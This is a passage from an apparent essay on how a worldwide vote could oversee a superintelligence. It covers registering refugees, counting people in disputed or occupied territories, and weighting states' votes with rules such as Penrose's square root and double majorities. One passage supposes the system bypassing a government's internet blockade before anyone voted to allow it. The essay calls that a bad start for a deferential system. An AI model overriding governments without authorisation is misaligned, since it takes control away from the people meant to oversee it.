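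The Iraqi programme had a budget of about $92 million, or nearly $350 per vote. At that rate, collecting a vote from every adult among the 35.6 million refugees in UNHCR's care would cost roughly $7.5 billion. Although that is a lot for an aid agency, it is very little compared with the cost of building a superintelligence.

Accuracy and safety are harder to achieve. International registers go out of date. The UN agency for Palestine refugees had 486,300 people on its register in Lebanon, but a digital identity check in 2025 found only 228,300 living there. Their data can also reach the wrong people. Bangladesh gave Myanmar details about the Rohingya, many of which came from a registration drive it had run jointly with UNHCR. Critics said in 2021 that many refugees hadn't knowingly agreed to this, while UNHCR said it had asked them. An international body that registered voters for a superintelligence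 would need to keep its records away from the governments those voters had fled, even if those governments helped pay for the work.

### Could a superintelligence simply find and ask everyone?

A superintelligence could remove much of the expense by interviewing people by phone in any language, helping them replace lost papers, and comparing millions of records to find duplicates. Some of the infrastructure already exists. Eichholtzer (2026), in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, counts 89 countries with digital IDs advanced enough for people to deal with officials remotely.

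Reaching the remaining people would still depend on whoever controls the territory where they live. Bangladesh cut off mobile internet in the Rohingya camps for nearly a year from September 2019, and a hostile government could do the same during a world vote. The system might be able to get around such a blockade with satellites or drones, but it would then be overriding a government before anyone had voted on whether it may do so, which is a bad start for a system meant to defer.

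People who have avoided every official list may also have good reasons not to be found. The superintelligence could promise to record only that a person had answered, without her name or location. But to stop her from answering twice, it would need to keep something unique to her, such as a scan of her iris. She would have to trust that no one could later make it search for her.

Since the system would help compile the list of people it answers to, humans would need a way to check how many it had missed. Census officials already check their own counts this way by doing a second one. Suppose the system lists 900 people in a district. A separate team then visits randomly chosen homes and meets 500 people, of whom 450 are on the list. The list seems to cover 90% of the population, so the district probably has about 1,000 people and the system has missed 100. The method assumes that the two counts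 are independent. In practice, people who hide from the first count are likely to hide from the second, so the estimate of missing people will usually be too low.

A random sample would avoid the need for a complete roll. Survey teams in poor countries often choose areas on a map, list the homes there and interview people in some of them, so they can reach people who have no papers. A worldwide sample of 100,000 people would measure opinion to within about 0.3 percentage points and include about 22 Rohingya on average. Sampling would also be much cheaper and safer than registering billions of people. But almost nobody would get to vote, and people might not accept an irreversible decision made for them by a small group chosen at random.

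The system might also predict what the missing people want, as it would under CEV. An example from Pellegrino counts against relying on prediction alone. A benevolent scientist called Jack installs a device that makes someone want an ice cream, whether or not she already wanted one. Pellegrino argues that even if she did, she isn't free, because Jack's will is among the causes of her choice. A superintelligence that only predicted a refugee's wishes wouldn't be manipulating her as Jack does, so the case against it is weaker. But unlike people with passports, the refugee would have no chance to change her mind or refuse. Prediction seems acceptable as a stopgap for people whom nobody can reach safely, provided they can correct it later.

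Even if a superintelligence found and talked with everyone, a citizenry vote would require someone to decide which country each person's answer counts toward. The answer of a Rohingya woman in a Bangladeshi camp, for example, could be counted with Myanmar's, with Bangladesh's or with neither. She could choose for herself, but if everyone had that right, people could move their votes to whichever country was most closely divided. A person count is the easiest of the four designs to repair because it doesn't need to assign her to a country.

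## Disputed territories and unrecognised states

Deciding which country someone belongs to is harder still when governments disagree about which countries exist. Arrhenius, following Whelan, points out that taking existing states as given offers no guidance where their borders are in dispute. Some theorists treat such disputes as matters of history and ask only what is fair within the resulting borders. Bloks (2024), in *Democratic Boundary Problems*, objects that new disputes keep arising. A list of states would have been contested in 2008, when Kosovo declared independence, in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, and in 2025, when Israel recognised Somaliland in December.

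### Three readings of "existing state"

Under the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), the source of the usual legal definition of a state, a state's political existence doesn't depend on recognition by others. Someone applying its four criteria would look at who actually runs a place, and would probably list both Taiwan and Somaliland. Only 16 countries, all in the Americas, had ratified the convention by 2016, but international lawyers everywhere use its criteria. Vijai Kumar (2024), in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, criticises the criteria as rigid and considers how peoples' right to self-determination affects them. The criteria don't include whether the inhabitants want their government, which matters a lot if the purpose of the list is to consult those inhabitants.

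On a rival theory, a state exists in law only if other states recognise it. Each government decides for itself whether to do so, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the territory. Bhutan recognised Croatia only in 2026, 35 years after Croatia declared independence. Balout (2026), in *Diplomatie : pourquoi tant d'États ne reconnaissent-ils toujours pas toutes les républiques post-yougoslaves ?*, describes recognition as one of the few diplomatic tools small countries have, which they readily trade for gain. The Montevideo Convention calls recognition irrevocable, but eight UN members have withdrawn their recognition of Kosovo.

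UN membership is the simplest test of statehood, since anyone can look up the 193 members. But the United Nations says it has no authority to recognise states and can only admit them as members. Article 4 of the UN Charter requires members to be "peace-loving" and able and willing to carry out its obligations. An applicant needs 9 of the 15 votes in the Security Council, with none of the five permanent members voting against, and then two-thirds of the vote in the General Assembly. Many experts think members decide on new applicants largely for political reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership in the United Nations and Its Specialized Agencies* (2014).

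A single permanent member of the Security Council can therefore keep a people off the list of United Nations members. China vetoed Bangladesh's application in 1972, which kept some 70 million people out of the UN until 1974. In April 2024 twelve members of the Council supported Palestine's application, but the United States vetoed it. Some countries also stay out by choice, as Switzerland did until 2002.

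Anyone who uses recognition rather than UN membership as the test has to say how much recognition is enough. If one UN member's recognition is enough, the newcomers include Palestine, Kosovo, Taiwan, Somaliland and the Sahrawi republic, which claims Western Sahara, but also Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises. If it takes more than half of the UN's members, Palestine and Kosovo still qualify, and so does the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which has diplomatic relations with over 180 members. A two-thirds rule would admit Palestine and the Holy See but not Kosovo. If recognition had to be unanimous, China would drop off the list, because 11 UN members recognise Taiwan's government instead. Under all these rules, existing UN members choose who else gets in.

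### Six contested places

The table shows how things stood in late 2026. The population figures are approximate, and the figure for occupied Ukraine is especially uncertain.

| Place | People | Who governs | Who recognises the claim | Under a list of UN members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 23 million | Its own elected government | 11 UN members and the Holy See | With China, or nowhere |
| Palestine | 5.5 million | Israel as occupier, with Palestinian authorities in parts | 157 UN members | Nowhere, as Palestine is only an observer |
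| Kosovo | 1.6 million | Its own elected government | About 110 UN members | With Serbia |
| Western Sahara | 600,000, plus some 170,000 refugees in Algeria | Morocco in most of it, the Polisario Front in the rest | 46 UN members recognise the Sahrawi republic | With Morocco, or nowhere |
| Somaliland | 6 million | Its own elected government, except in parts of the east | Israel | With Somalia |
| Russian-occupied Ukraine | Perhaps 5 million | Russia | Few governments accept Russia's annexations | With Ukraine, whose officials can't reach them |

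Taiwan lost its place at the UN in 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. Twelve governments still have formal relations with Taiwan, according to Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026). In September 2026, five ambassadors from its allies wrote to the Secretary-General asking the UN to include Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *Allies call for Taiwan's inclusion in joint letter to United Nations*, 2026), but China can veto any application for membership.

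Kenya, Sudan, Syria and the Bahamas recognised Kosovo in 2025, but no country has done so in 2026, according to Morina (2026) in *Politika e Jashtme*. Five members of the European Union (Spain, Cyprus, Greece, Romania and Slovakia) still refuse to recognise it. Genita C (2026) notes in *Çfarë po bën Kosova për t'ia ndryshuar mendjen pesëshes së BE-së?* that Kosovo can't join the EU without the agreement of every member. Palestine faces a similar problem at the UN, though only five countries have a veto there, compared with 27 in the EU.

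Somaliland is the hardest case for relying on the UN's list of members. It has governed itself since 1991 and has its own passport and flag (Majumdar, 2025, *Israel becomes first nation to recognize Somaliland*). In 2017 it used iris scans to stop people from registering twice for its presidential election. In Somalia's 2022 elections, by contrast, the lower house of parliament was elected by delegates whom clan elders had helped select. Under the UN's list, Somalilanders, who already have a voter register, would therefore be represented through a state whose national elections didn't use one. Somaliland's leaders also appeal to the colonial-border rule, because British Somaliland was independent for five days in 1960 before it joined Somalia.

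But GhanaWeb (2025) reports that some communities in eastern Somaliland don't support the separatist government. Giving Somaliland a constituency within its old colonial borders would still put them under that government. Nobody has a reliable count of these communities or of the rest of Somaliland's population. The figure of six million comes from the headline of an article about the president's visit to Israel, *'The thanks of six million Somaliland Muslims'* (Eichner, 2026), rather than from a census.

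### Counted through the wrong government, twice, or not at all

If governments vote and the voters are the UN's members, Beijing would vote on behalf of Taiwan and Belgrade on behalf of Kosovo, though most people in both places reject those governments' authority. If citizens vote instead, the same people would probably have no vote, since Beijing doesn't keep Taiwan's electoral roll and couldn't send officials there. They would still belong to a constituency on paper, so their exclusion might be easy to overlook.

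Limiting the vote to citizens of UN member states would wrongly exclude Palestinians in the West Bank. The roughly half a million Israeli settlers there, not counting East Jerusalem, would vote with Israel, but Palestinians in the next village would have no vote, because Palestine isn't a UN member and they aren't Israeli citizens.

Other people could vote twice. Many Serbs in Kosovo have Serbian citizenship and can vote in both countries' elections. When Kosovo refused to allow Serbian polling stations on its territory in 2022, some travelled to Serbia to vote. In occupied Ukraine, Russian officials have pressed people to take Russian passports by making it hard to get a pension or medical care without one. Ukraine still considers these people its citizens, so both countries could include them on their electoral rolls. If each government's votes depended on the population it reported, Russia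 and Ukraine could both count Crimea's roughly two million inhabitants.

The six places have about 42 million people between them, roughly one in 200 people worldwide. If a worldwide count of individuals left them all out, and their support for a proposal was 20 percentage points lower than everyone else's, the result would be off by only about 0.1 points. In a vote with one answer per state, adding Taiwan, Palestine, Kosovo, the Sahrawi republic and Somaliland would add five votes to 193, which could change a close result.

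The mistake would be far more serious under territorial self-rule. If the superintelligence treated Taiwan as part of China and deferred to China's people on matters inside China, mainlanders would outnumber Taiwanese by about sixty to one, even on questions about Taiwan's own schools or army. The system might then carry out an annexation that Beijing has never achieved, only because its designers had used a list from the UN.

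### Citizens without an equal vote

Some citizens of a recognised state lack an equal vote in it. The 3.2 million people of Puerto Rico are the largest such group in the United States. Congress made Puerto Ricans citizens in 1917, but residents of the island can't vote for president, and their one delegate in the House of Representatives can't vote on the final passage of laws. These limits depend on where a citizen lives, so an American who moves from Ohio to Puerto Rico can't vote for president, while one who moves to Spain still can, by post.

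If governments vote, a president whom Puerto Ricans had no part in electing would decide for them. A vote among citizens could easily include them if the organisers based eligibility on citizenship rather than on the rolls for presidential elections. Most people born in American Samoa are American nationals but not citizens, so including them would require extending eligibility to nationals.

The Cook Islands, in the South Pacific, are harder to classify because they govern themselves, but all their nationals are also citizens of New Zealand. The United States recognises them as a sovereign state, but France doesn't. The organisers could count the islanders with New Zealand or separately, as long as they didn't count them twice.

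An equal vote in the governing state's elections doesn't always satisfy people in a dependent territory. France lets voters in New Caledonia elect members of its parliament and vote for president. But the territory's provincial elections have used a restricted roll, which excluded most people who arrived after 1998. In May 2024 the French parliament moved to admit residents who had lived there for ten years, and more than a dozen people died in the unrest that followed. Many of the indigenous Kanak people feared that newcomers would outvote them on independence. They wanted influence over their own islands, which voting in the much larger French electorate didn't give them.

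### How the voting area can fix the result

Arrhenius asked who should approve a treaty on Northern Ireland. The same question arises about a vote on whether Northern Ireland should leave the United Kingdom and join the Republic of Ireland. The voters could be the people of the whole United Kingdom, of Northern Ireland alone, or of the whole island of Ireland. Bloks thinks secession would be much more likely to pass if only people in Northern Ireland voted than if the rest of the United Kingdom voted too.

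Suppose everyone votes on the same day, with these invented results:

| Where people vote | For unity | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | 480,000 | 520,000 |
| Republic of Ireland | 1,700,000 | 800,000 |
| Great Britain | 12,000,000 | 18,000,000 |

The result of a vote on Irish unity depends on which electorate is counted, even if no voter changes their mind. Unity loses in Northern Ireland with 48% of the vote and in the United Kingdom as a whole with about 40%, but wins across the island of Ireland with about 62%.

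The choice of area also changes how much the people of Northern Ireland matter. In the count for the whole United Kingdom, unity would lose by 18 million votes to 13 million even if every voter in Northern Ireland supported it. In the count for the whole island, unity needs just over 50,000 votes from Northern Ireland, so it would win even if nearly 95% of voters there opposed it. Only the count for Northern Ireland depends on what most people there want, but Irish nationalists have a reason to distrust it too, because they object to the border that defines the area.

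Under the Good Friday Agreement, unity instead requires separate consent in Northern Ireland and in the Republic. With the invented figures, unity would fail, but it would pass if slightly more than 20,000 people in Northern Ireland changed their votes. Although no theory of democracy produces this rule, it has authority because voters in both places approved the agreement in 1998, long before anyone knew how a vote on unity would go. This is a good model for other disputes, but it works only if the opponents can agree on a voting area in advance.

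The UN planned a referendum for 1992 on whether Western Sahara should become independent or join Morocco. Morocco and the Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, both understood that the voter list would probably decide the outcome, and they argued for years about who could vote. UN officials examined nearly 200,000 applicants and accepted about 86,000. Some 130,000 appeals followed, and the referendum has never taken place.

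Governments can also choose a voting area that leaves out the disputed territory. In December 2023 Venezuela held a referendum on making a Venezuelan state out of Essequibo, which is about two-thirds of Guyana. Officials reported that over 95% of voters agreed. The roughly 125,000 people who live in Essequibo had no vote.

### Counting people without ruling on sovereignty

The organisers of a world vote could ask Taiwan's people a question without deciding whether Taiwan is a country. They could ask whoever holds the local register to run the vote, publish the results under a geographical name, and state that the name implies nothing about sovereignty. Diplomats already do this. Taiwan competes in the Olympics as Chinese Taipei, the name MacAskill's plan would also use, and belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". Since 2012 Kosovo has attended regional meetings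 in the Balkans with an asterisk after its name and a footnote saying that the name doesn't prejudge its status.

In a person count, this repair is nearly complete, because each ballot counts directly towards the world total. In a vote by state, the organisers would still have to decide whether Taiwan's result is a separate answer or part of China's. They could calculate the world result both ways for each dispute, and six disputes would give only 64 versions. If a proposal wins by 110 states to 83, five more votes against it make no difference, and nobody has to rule on the disputes. If it wins by 98 to 95, five more votes against would defeat it, and the organisers should probably treat the result as undecided, because an irreversible decision shouldn't depend on whether Somaliland is a state.

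Both claimants could also register a reservation, a formal statement that taking part doesn't concede their claim. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has a strong version of this. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, some of them overlapping, and under the treaty nothing anyone does while it is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. This has held for more than sixty years, though it helps that nobody lives there permanently. China might refuse even with such a clause, since it objects to many international bodies that treat Taiwan separately. The organisers would have to choose between including Taiwan's 23 million people and keeping the cooperation of a government that controls access to 1.4 billion. Most would choose China, so it's important to get the reservation into the rules before any government can threaten to withdraw over it.

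Making de facto authorities observers, who can speak but usually can't vote, would be easier to agree on but worth much less. Palestine has had this status at the UN since 2012, and in 2024 the General Assembly gave it more rights, including the right to submit proposals, but still no vote. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016 and lost its invitation after its voters elected a president whom Beijing disliked. Observer status that depends on the rival claimant's goodwill will tend to be withdrawn when the two sides disagree most. It could still be useful to Somaliland, because in a vote among governments the government in Mogadishu would otherwise speak for Somalilanders unchallenged.

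The decision to grant an observer's seat should also depend on who is asking for it. Taiwan's government has won free elections, while the officials Russia installed in Donetsk have not, and hearing them would give Russia a second spokesman.

### Does counting people under an occupier reward conquest?

The Montevideo Convention obliges its parties not to recognise territorial gains made by force, and that principle is now part of general international law. Ukrainians could reasonably worry that a world vote would weaken it. If organisers use voter registers and ballots from occupied Mariupol, they may seem to accept Russia's control of the city.

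The worry is justified if the occupier gets the votes. Suppose votes follow population, and a state of 100 million seizes a region with 5 million people from a neighbour of 40 million. Before the invasion, the larger state led by 60 million. If the captured people count toward the invader, its lead grows to 70 million. If they are left out, its lead still grows to 65 million, and the invader has deprived 5 million people who probably oppose it of a vote. The lead stays at 60 million only if they are still counted with the state they were taken from.

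International law already treats the people of an occupied territory separately from the occupier's claim to it. In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that South Africa's rule over Namibia was illegal and told states not to recognise it. The court added that non-recognition shouldn't harm Namibians, and that South Africa's registration of births, deaths and marriages there could still be valid. By the same reasoning, organisers could use an occupier's records to find people without accepting its claim to the land.

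The organisers shouldn't let an occupier run the vote. In September 2022, Russian-appointed officials held "referendums" in four occupied regions of Ukraine. In some places they went door to door with armed men, and they reported that 99% of voters in Donetsk wanted to join Russia. A superintelligence might be able to contact people privately, but a soldier can still look at someone's phone. Until people in occupied areas can answer safely, Ukraine's total could include those who have fled, and the organisers could record those who remain as missing instead of guessing that they agree with either side. This is unsatisfactory, because an occupation can last for decades, but it would be better than counting forced answers.

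People who move in after a conquest complicate this. Many Russians have moved to Crimea since 2014, and many Moroccans have moved to Western Sahara since 1975. A cutoff date before the invasion would keep them off the territory's roll, but they could still take part in the world vote with their own country. That seems fair for someone who moved to Crimea in 2015. It is harder to justify for a woman of 30 whose Moroccan grandparents settled in Western Sahara and who has never lived anywhere else. Under a person count, she would get one vote wherever she belongs, but under self-rule somebody would have to decide where that is, since she and the Sahrawi refugees in Algeria could both claim a say over the same land.

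Special treatment for disputed places could also encourage governments to invent disputes. If every claim made a neighbour's votes provisional, Venezuela could make votes across much of Guyana provisional just by repeating its claim to Essequibo. The organisers could limit the special rules to places that had a separate government, or were under occupation, on a date before anyone proposed the vote. Essequibo wouldn't qualify, because Guyana governs it and its people already vote in Guyanese elections.

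## How many votes each state should have

Even if everyone agreed on which states exist, the organisers of a world vote would have to decide how much each state's answer counts, unless they used a person count. For a government vote or a citizenry vote, this decision matters a great deal because states differ so much in size.

The United Nations' current population estimates, in *World Population Prospects 2024*, run to 2023. Figures for later years are projections, such as the 1.477 billion that Worldometer's *Most populous countries* gives for India in 2026. In 2023, India had about 1.438 billion people and Tuvalu, a group of Pacific atolls, had 9,816, so India had about 146,500 times as many. The calculations here use the 2023 estimates for the 193 UN members unless they specify another year and, for simplicity, count every resident as a voter.

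### One state, one vote

The UN General Assembly gives each member one vote. If every member votes, 97 votes make a majority. The 97 smallest members by population, from Tuvalu up to Israel, have about 278 million people, or 3.4% of the world's population. Important questions require a two-thirds majority, which the 129 smallest members could supply with 8.7% of the world's population.

In a citizenry vote, the winning side would need only a bare majority in each of the 97 states, so in principle about 1.7% of humanity could outvote everyone else.

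This extreme case is very unlikely, since Iceland, Laos, Qatar and Israel don't vote as a bloc. But a majority of people can also lose in a less contrived vote. Suppose the 100 smallest states support a proposal by 55% to 45%, and the other 93 oppose it by 70% to 30%.

| Group of states | State votes | People for | People against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 smallest | 100 for | 169 million | 138 million |
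| 93 largest | 93 against | 2,321 million | 5,417 million |
| Total | Passes, 100 to 93 | 2,490 million | 5,555 million |

The proposal passes even though 69% of people oppose it. Each Tuvaluan's share of a state vote is 146,500 times as large as each Indian's.

Forethought rejects equal votes for this reason, noting that around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. That count is too high for UN members. The United States had 343 million people in 2023, and only 64 members had fewer than about 3.4 million, the population at which the ratio reaches 100. Greece, the hundredth-smallest member, would have a ratio of about 34. The count may come from a list that also includes dependent territories and a few other non-members, such as Guam, Greenland and Kosovo, because 105 places on that list have populations below 3.4 million.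 The objection to equal votes still largely holds, because 64 states are a third of the Assembly.

### Votes in proportion to population

The obvious alternative is to give each state votes in proportion to its population. India would then have nearly 18% of the votes and Tuvalu about 0.0001%. The seven largest states (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) would have 52% between them, so they could outvote the other 186.

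Weighting votes by population comes much closer to counting people, but a majority of people can still lose if each state casts all its votes the same way. Suppose each of the seven largest states supports a proposal by 51% to 49%, while the rest of the world opposes it by 70% to 30%. The proposal wins 52% of the weighted votes with the support of only 41% of people. This happens because the seven states cast all their votes for the proposal, even though nearly half their citizens oppose it.

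Better weights can make such reversals rarer but can't rule them out. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* calls the gap between the council's vote and the popular vote the *democracy deficit*, and notes that no choice of weights makes it zero for every pattern of opinion. Letting states split their votes would remove it. If 51% of Nigerians say yes, 51% of Nigeria's votes could go to yes and 49% to no. With proportional weights and equal turnout, the result would be the same as counting individual votes. This is a good fix for a citizenry vote, but it removes most of the reason for having states answer as units.

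Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, accept weights based on total population because children and non-citizens are represented in a democracy even though they can't vote. But these weights give each voter more influence where a smaller share of people vote. More than half the people in Niger are under 18, compared with about one in seven in Japan, so a Nigerien adult would carry roughly twice the weight of a Japanese adult. This seems fair if adults can be trusted to vote in their children's interests, and it gives children some indirect weight in decisions about a future they will live in longer than adults will.

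### Why a state's votes are not the same as its power

A state with twice as many votes doesn't necessarily have twice as much influence. Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972, but it had no influence on the outcome (Petróczy 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). The other five members had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. Any combination of their votes added up to an even number, so it could never be 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have made a difference.

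A large voter can have more power than its share of the votes suggests. Petróczy considers a body in which one member has 20% of the votes and many small members share the rest equally. With 100 small members, each has 0.8%. If the small members vote at random, their votes mostly cancel out, and the large member decides the result about 99% of the time. On the *Banzhaf index*, which compares how often each member can change the result when all combinations of votes are equally likely, the large member has 74% of the power.

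If votes were proportional to population, India and China would each have almost 18% of them, so the same effect could make them more powerful than their populations suggest. How much more depends on whether other states vote independently. If the Gulf states or most of the European Union vote together, their votes stop cancelling out, and India and China decide fewer results.

Organisers can also bring each state's voting power closer to its share of the votes by changing the threshold for a decision. Petróczy studied the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Its 191 members each get the same number of basic votes, plus more according to their quotas, which roughly reflect the size of their economies. Most decisions need a simple majority, but Petróczy found that power would match votes most closely with a threshold of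 58% or 59%. Some important decisions need 85%, which gives the United States a veto because it has more than 15% of the votes. People would need to agree on the threshold for a world vote as carefully as on how many votes each state gets.

### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed the best-known mathematical rule for weighting states, under which each country's votes in the UN General Assembly would be proportional to the square root of its population. He designed it for almost exactly this problem. Machover (2007) writes in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* that Penrose, like many people then, hoped the UN would grow into a kind of federal world government.

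Penrose wanted every person in the world to have the same chance of deciding the result. A voter decides it only if her vote changes her country's answer and that answer changes the world result.

Suppose a country has N voters, an odd number, and each decides by tossing a fair coin. One of them, Ana, changes the country's answer only if the other N − 1 split evenly. Write N − 1 as 2m. The others can vote in 2^(2m) equally likely ways, and (2m)!/(m! × m!) of those are even splits, so the probability that Ana decides is

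(2m)! / (m! × m! × 2^(2m)).

With five voters, m is 2 and the probability is 6/16, or 37.5%. For large numbers, Stirling's formula says that m! is close to √(2πm) × (m/e)^m. If we substitute this into the fraction, nearly everything cancels and leaves 1/√(πm). Since m is about N/2, Ana's chance is about

√(2/(πN)).

Even for five voters, this approximation gives 35.7%, which is close to the exact answer. It gives about 1 in 124 for Tuvalu and about 1 in 47,500 for India. India has 146,500 times as many people as Tuvalu, but an Indian's chance of deciding her country's answer is only 383 times smaller, because the chance falls with the square root of the population.

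Suppose a country's chance of deciding the world result is proportional to its number of votes, w, which is roughly true when there are many countries and none is dominant. Ana's chance of deciding the world result is then proportional to w/√N. If w is proportional to N, Ana's power grows with √N, so an Indian has 383 times the power of a Tuvaluan. If every country has the same w, the Tuvaluan has 383 times the power of the Indian. They have equal power only if w is proportional to √N.

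Under this rule, India would have 383 times as many votes as Tuvalu and about 4.6% of the world's total. States with about 19% of the world's people could hold a simple majority of the votes. Machover describes a formula for the threshold at which states' power most closely matches their votes. For today's UN members it gives about 55.5%, though he doesn't think the exact figure is essential. For the European Union, the formula gave 61.6%, but any threshold between about 55% and 69% would have worked nearly as well.

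Machover supports the rule but admits that politicians have shown little interest in it. Poland argued for it at an EU summit in 2007, but almost no other country did. It is hard to explain why a country with four times the population should get only twice the votes, and large countries have an obvious reason to oppose the rule.

### Real voters are not independent coins

The derivation is correct, but it assumes that each person votes as if by flipping a coin. If that were true, a vote in India would practically never be more lopsided than 50.01% to 49.99%. In real elections, many people change their minds for the same reason, such as a recession or a scandal, so results in large countries aren't nearly that close.

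Gelman and colleagues tested the coin model against the results of American presidential elections in each state from 1960 to 2000. Under the model, the winning margin, as a share of the vote, should shrink in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of voters. The best fit was n^(−0.16), so margins were only slightly smaller in large states. They found similar patterns in elections for state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections.

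They then used a simulation to check that shared swings were responsible. They adjusted the results so that every election was tied nationally, and randomly assigned congressional districts to imaginary states, which removed the tendency of neighbouring districts to move together. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the coin model predicts.

If margins don't depend on a country's size, each country's votes should be proportional to its number of voters. Suppose the share voting yes could be anything from 40% to 60%, with every value equally likely. In a country with N voters, one voter's chance of being decisive is then about 5/N, instead of √(2/(πN)). This is about 1 in 2,000 for a Tuvaluan and 1 in 290 million for an Indian. The Indian's chance is 146,500 times smaller, so India needs 146,500 times as many votes as Tuvalu to make up for it.

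Gelman and colleagues conclude that giving states votes in proportion to their population is "basically fair". Votes proportional to population raised to the power of 0.9 fit their data best, but they hesitate to recommend this rule because the proportional one is simpler and nearly the same. Under the 0.9 rule, Tuvalu would have about 3.3 times as many votes per person as India.

Defenders of the square root reply that a constitution should treat all possible patterns of votes alike, because nobody can know how future voters will behave. But Gelman and colleagues point out that a model can treat every voter the same way and still allow people in the same country to be more likely to agree. We can expect Indians' votes on immortality to be related even if we can't predict how they will vote.

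*On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion about questions of degree, such as how fast to settle other planets. In its model, each country takes the position of its median citizen, so half its people want something faster and half want something slower. If individual opinions vary in the same way in every country, a large country's median is more predictable and tends to lie near the middle of world opinion, where the decision usually falls. This already gives large countries an advantage, and square-root weights correct for it. If opinion differs mainly between countries, the advantage disappears and weights roughly proportional to population are fair.

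*Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) suggests that nations will differ because people in one nation usually share more history, traditions and language with each other than with outsiders. Religion would probably add to these differences on questions about death or the family. Gelman's evidence comes from elections between parties, which campaign hard to keep contests close. A referendum on a new moral question lacks that pressure towards a tie, so the coin model would probably do even worse there.

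Under the square-root rule, people's voting power also depends heavily on how they happen to be divided into states. The EU's 27 members have about 451 million people, less than a third of India's population, but their square-root votes add up to about 2.4 times India's. If India split into 28 equal countries, its people would have more than five times as many votes as before. Proportional weights avoid this problem because splitting a country doesn't change its people's total votes.

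### Degressive weights and the Intelsat pool

The square root is one kind of *degressive weighting*, a rule that gives larger states more votes than smaller ones, but fewer votes per person. The European Parliament uses a less mathematical version. The EU treaty gives each country at least 6 seats and at most 96. Germany has 96 and Malta has 6, so each German member represents about 881,000 people and each Maltese member about 89,000. If these limits applied to the world, India would have 16 times as many seats as Tuvalu, and a Tuvaluan would have about 9,200 times as much representation as an Indian.

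European governments got their seats through political negotiations rather than a fixed formula, and the allocation doesn't automatically follow the degressive principle, according to a resolution in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024). On the UN's figures, a Spanish seat represents slightly more people than an Italian one, although Italy has the larger population. Bargaining can produce a tolerable result among 27 governments that deal with each other every week, but it would be a worse way to set weights for a vote on the future of humanity, because every government would know exactly how much another seat was worth.

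A study for the European Parliament describes a formula called the Power Compromise. Every country gets the same number of base seats, and the formula divides the rest by population, which it may raise to a power to favor smaller countries more. In one example, each of the 27 countries gets 4 base seats, for a total of 108 of the 720 seats, or 15%.

In the pool of equity that MacAskill's Intelsat plan for Forethought sets aside for countries in good standing, the equal part is much larger, at half. If M countries with total population P take part, a country with population N gets this fraction of the pool:

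0.5/M + 0.5 × N/P.

If all 193 UN members take part, Tuvalu gets 0.26% of the pool and India gets 9.2%, so each Tuvaluan has about 4,100 times an Indian's share. This is much lower than 146,500 but still very unequal. Nearly all of Tuvalu's share comes from the half of the pool that is divided equally among states, which gives Tuvalu's 9,816 people as much as India's 1.438 billion. If the equal part were 15%, as in the European example, and the rest followed population, the ratio would be about 750.

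| Rule | Votes or share for a state with population N | India's total for each 1 of Tuvalu's | A Tuvaluan's share for each 1 of an Indian's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 | 1 | 146,500 |
| European Parliament's limits | From 6 to 96 | 16 | 9,200 |
| Half equal, half by population | 0.5/M + 0.5 × N/P | 35 | 4,100 |
| 15% equal, 85% by population | 0.15/M + 0.85 × N/P | 196 | 750 |
| Square root | √N | 383 | 383 |
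| 0.9 power | N^0.9 | 44,600 | 3.3 |
| Proportional | N | 146,500 | 1 |

The last column compares shares, which differ from Penrose's chance of being decisive. Under his assumptions, square-root weighting gives both people equal power, even though the Tuvaluan's share is 383 times as large. Gelman's evidence suggests that, with real voters, most of that difference in shares would also be a difference in power.

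### Requiring a majority of both states and people

Organisers could also count both states and population, and require a proposal to win on both counts. The Council of the EU adopts about 80% of EU laws this way, according to its *Qualified majority*. A proposal needs the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

In a world vote with the same thresholds, a proposal would need 107 states and 65% of the people. The small states could no longer pass anything alone, and neither could the seven largest. But any 87 states could block a proposal, and the 87 smallest have only 2.4% of the world's population. India and China had 35.4% of the world's people in 2023, enough to block a proposal that every other country supported. By Worldometer's figures for 2026, they have 34.8%, slightly too few to do so.

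The EU requires a blocking minority to include at least four countries, which prevents two large states from vetoing a decision on their own, as the Centre for European Reform notes. A world vote could use the same rule. It could also use lower thresholds for reversible decisions, such as simple majorities of both states and people.

The EU's population test is flawed because it counts everyone in a country whose government votes yes, including those who disagree. A citizenry vote could count ballots instead. Switzerland does this for changes to its constitution, which need a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons. This rule blocks any proposal that most voters oppose, but it can also block one that most support. In 2020, a proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad failed because most cantons opposed it, even though 50.7% of voters supported it.

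Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when a proposal fails. A bias towards waiting is probably good when the proposal would start something irreversible. But if the proposal is to let a superintelligence release a cure for ageing, people die while the states and the voters disagree, so blocking it is a serious decision too. The organisers would have to say in advance what the system does when the two counts conflict.

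### The case for giving small states more

The best argument for small states is about what happens to them over many votes. Alder, Birch and Cedar, the imaginary countries from earlier, have 100 million, 30 million and 20 million adult citizens. Suppose the people in each country always agree with each other, and each country is equally likely to want yes or no on any question.

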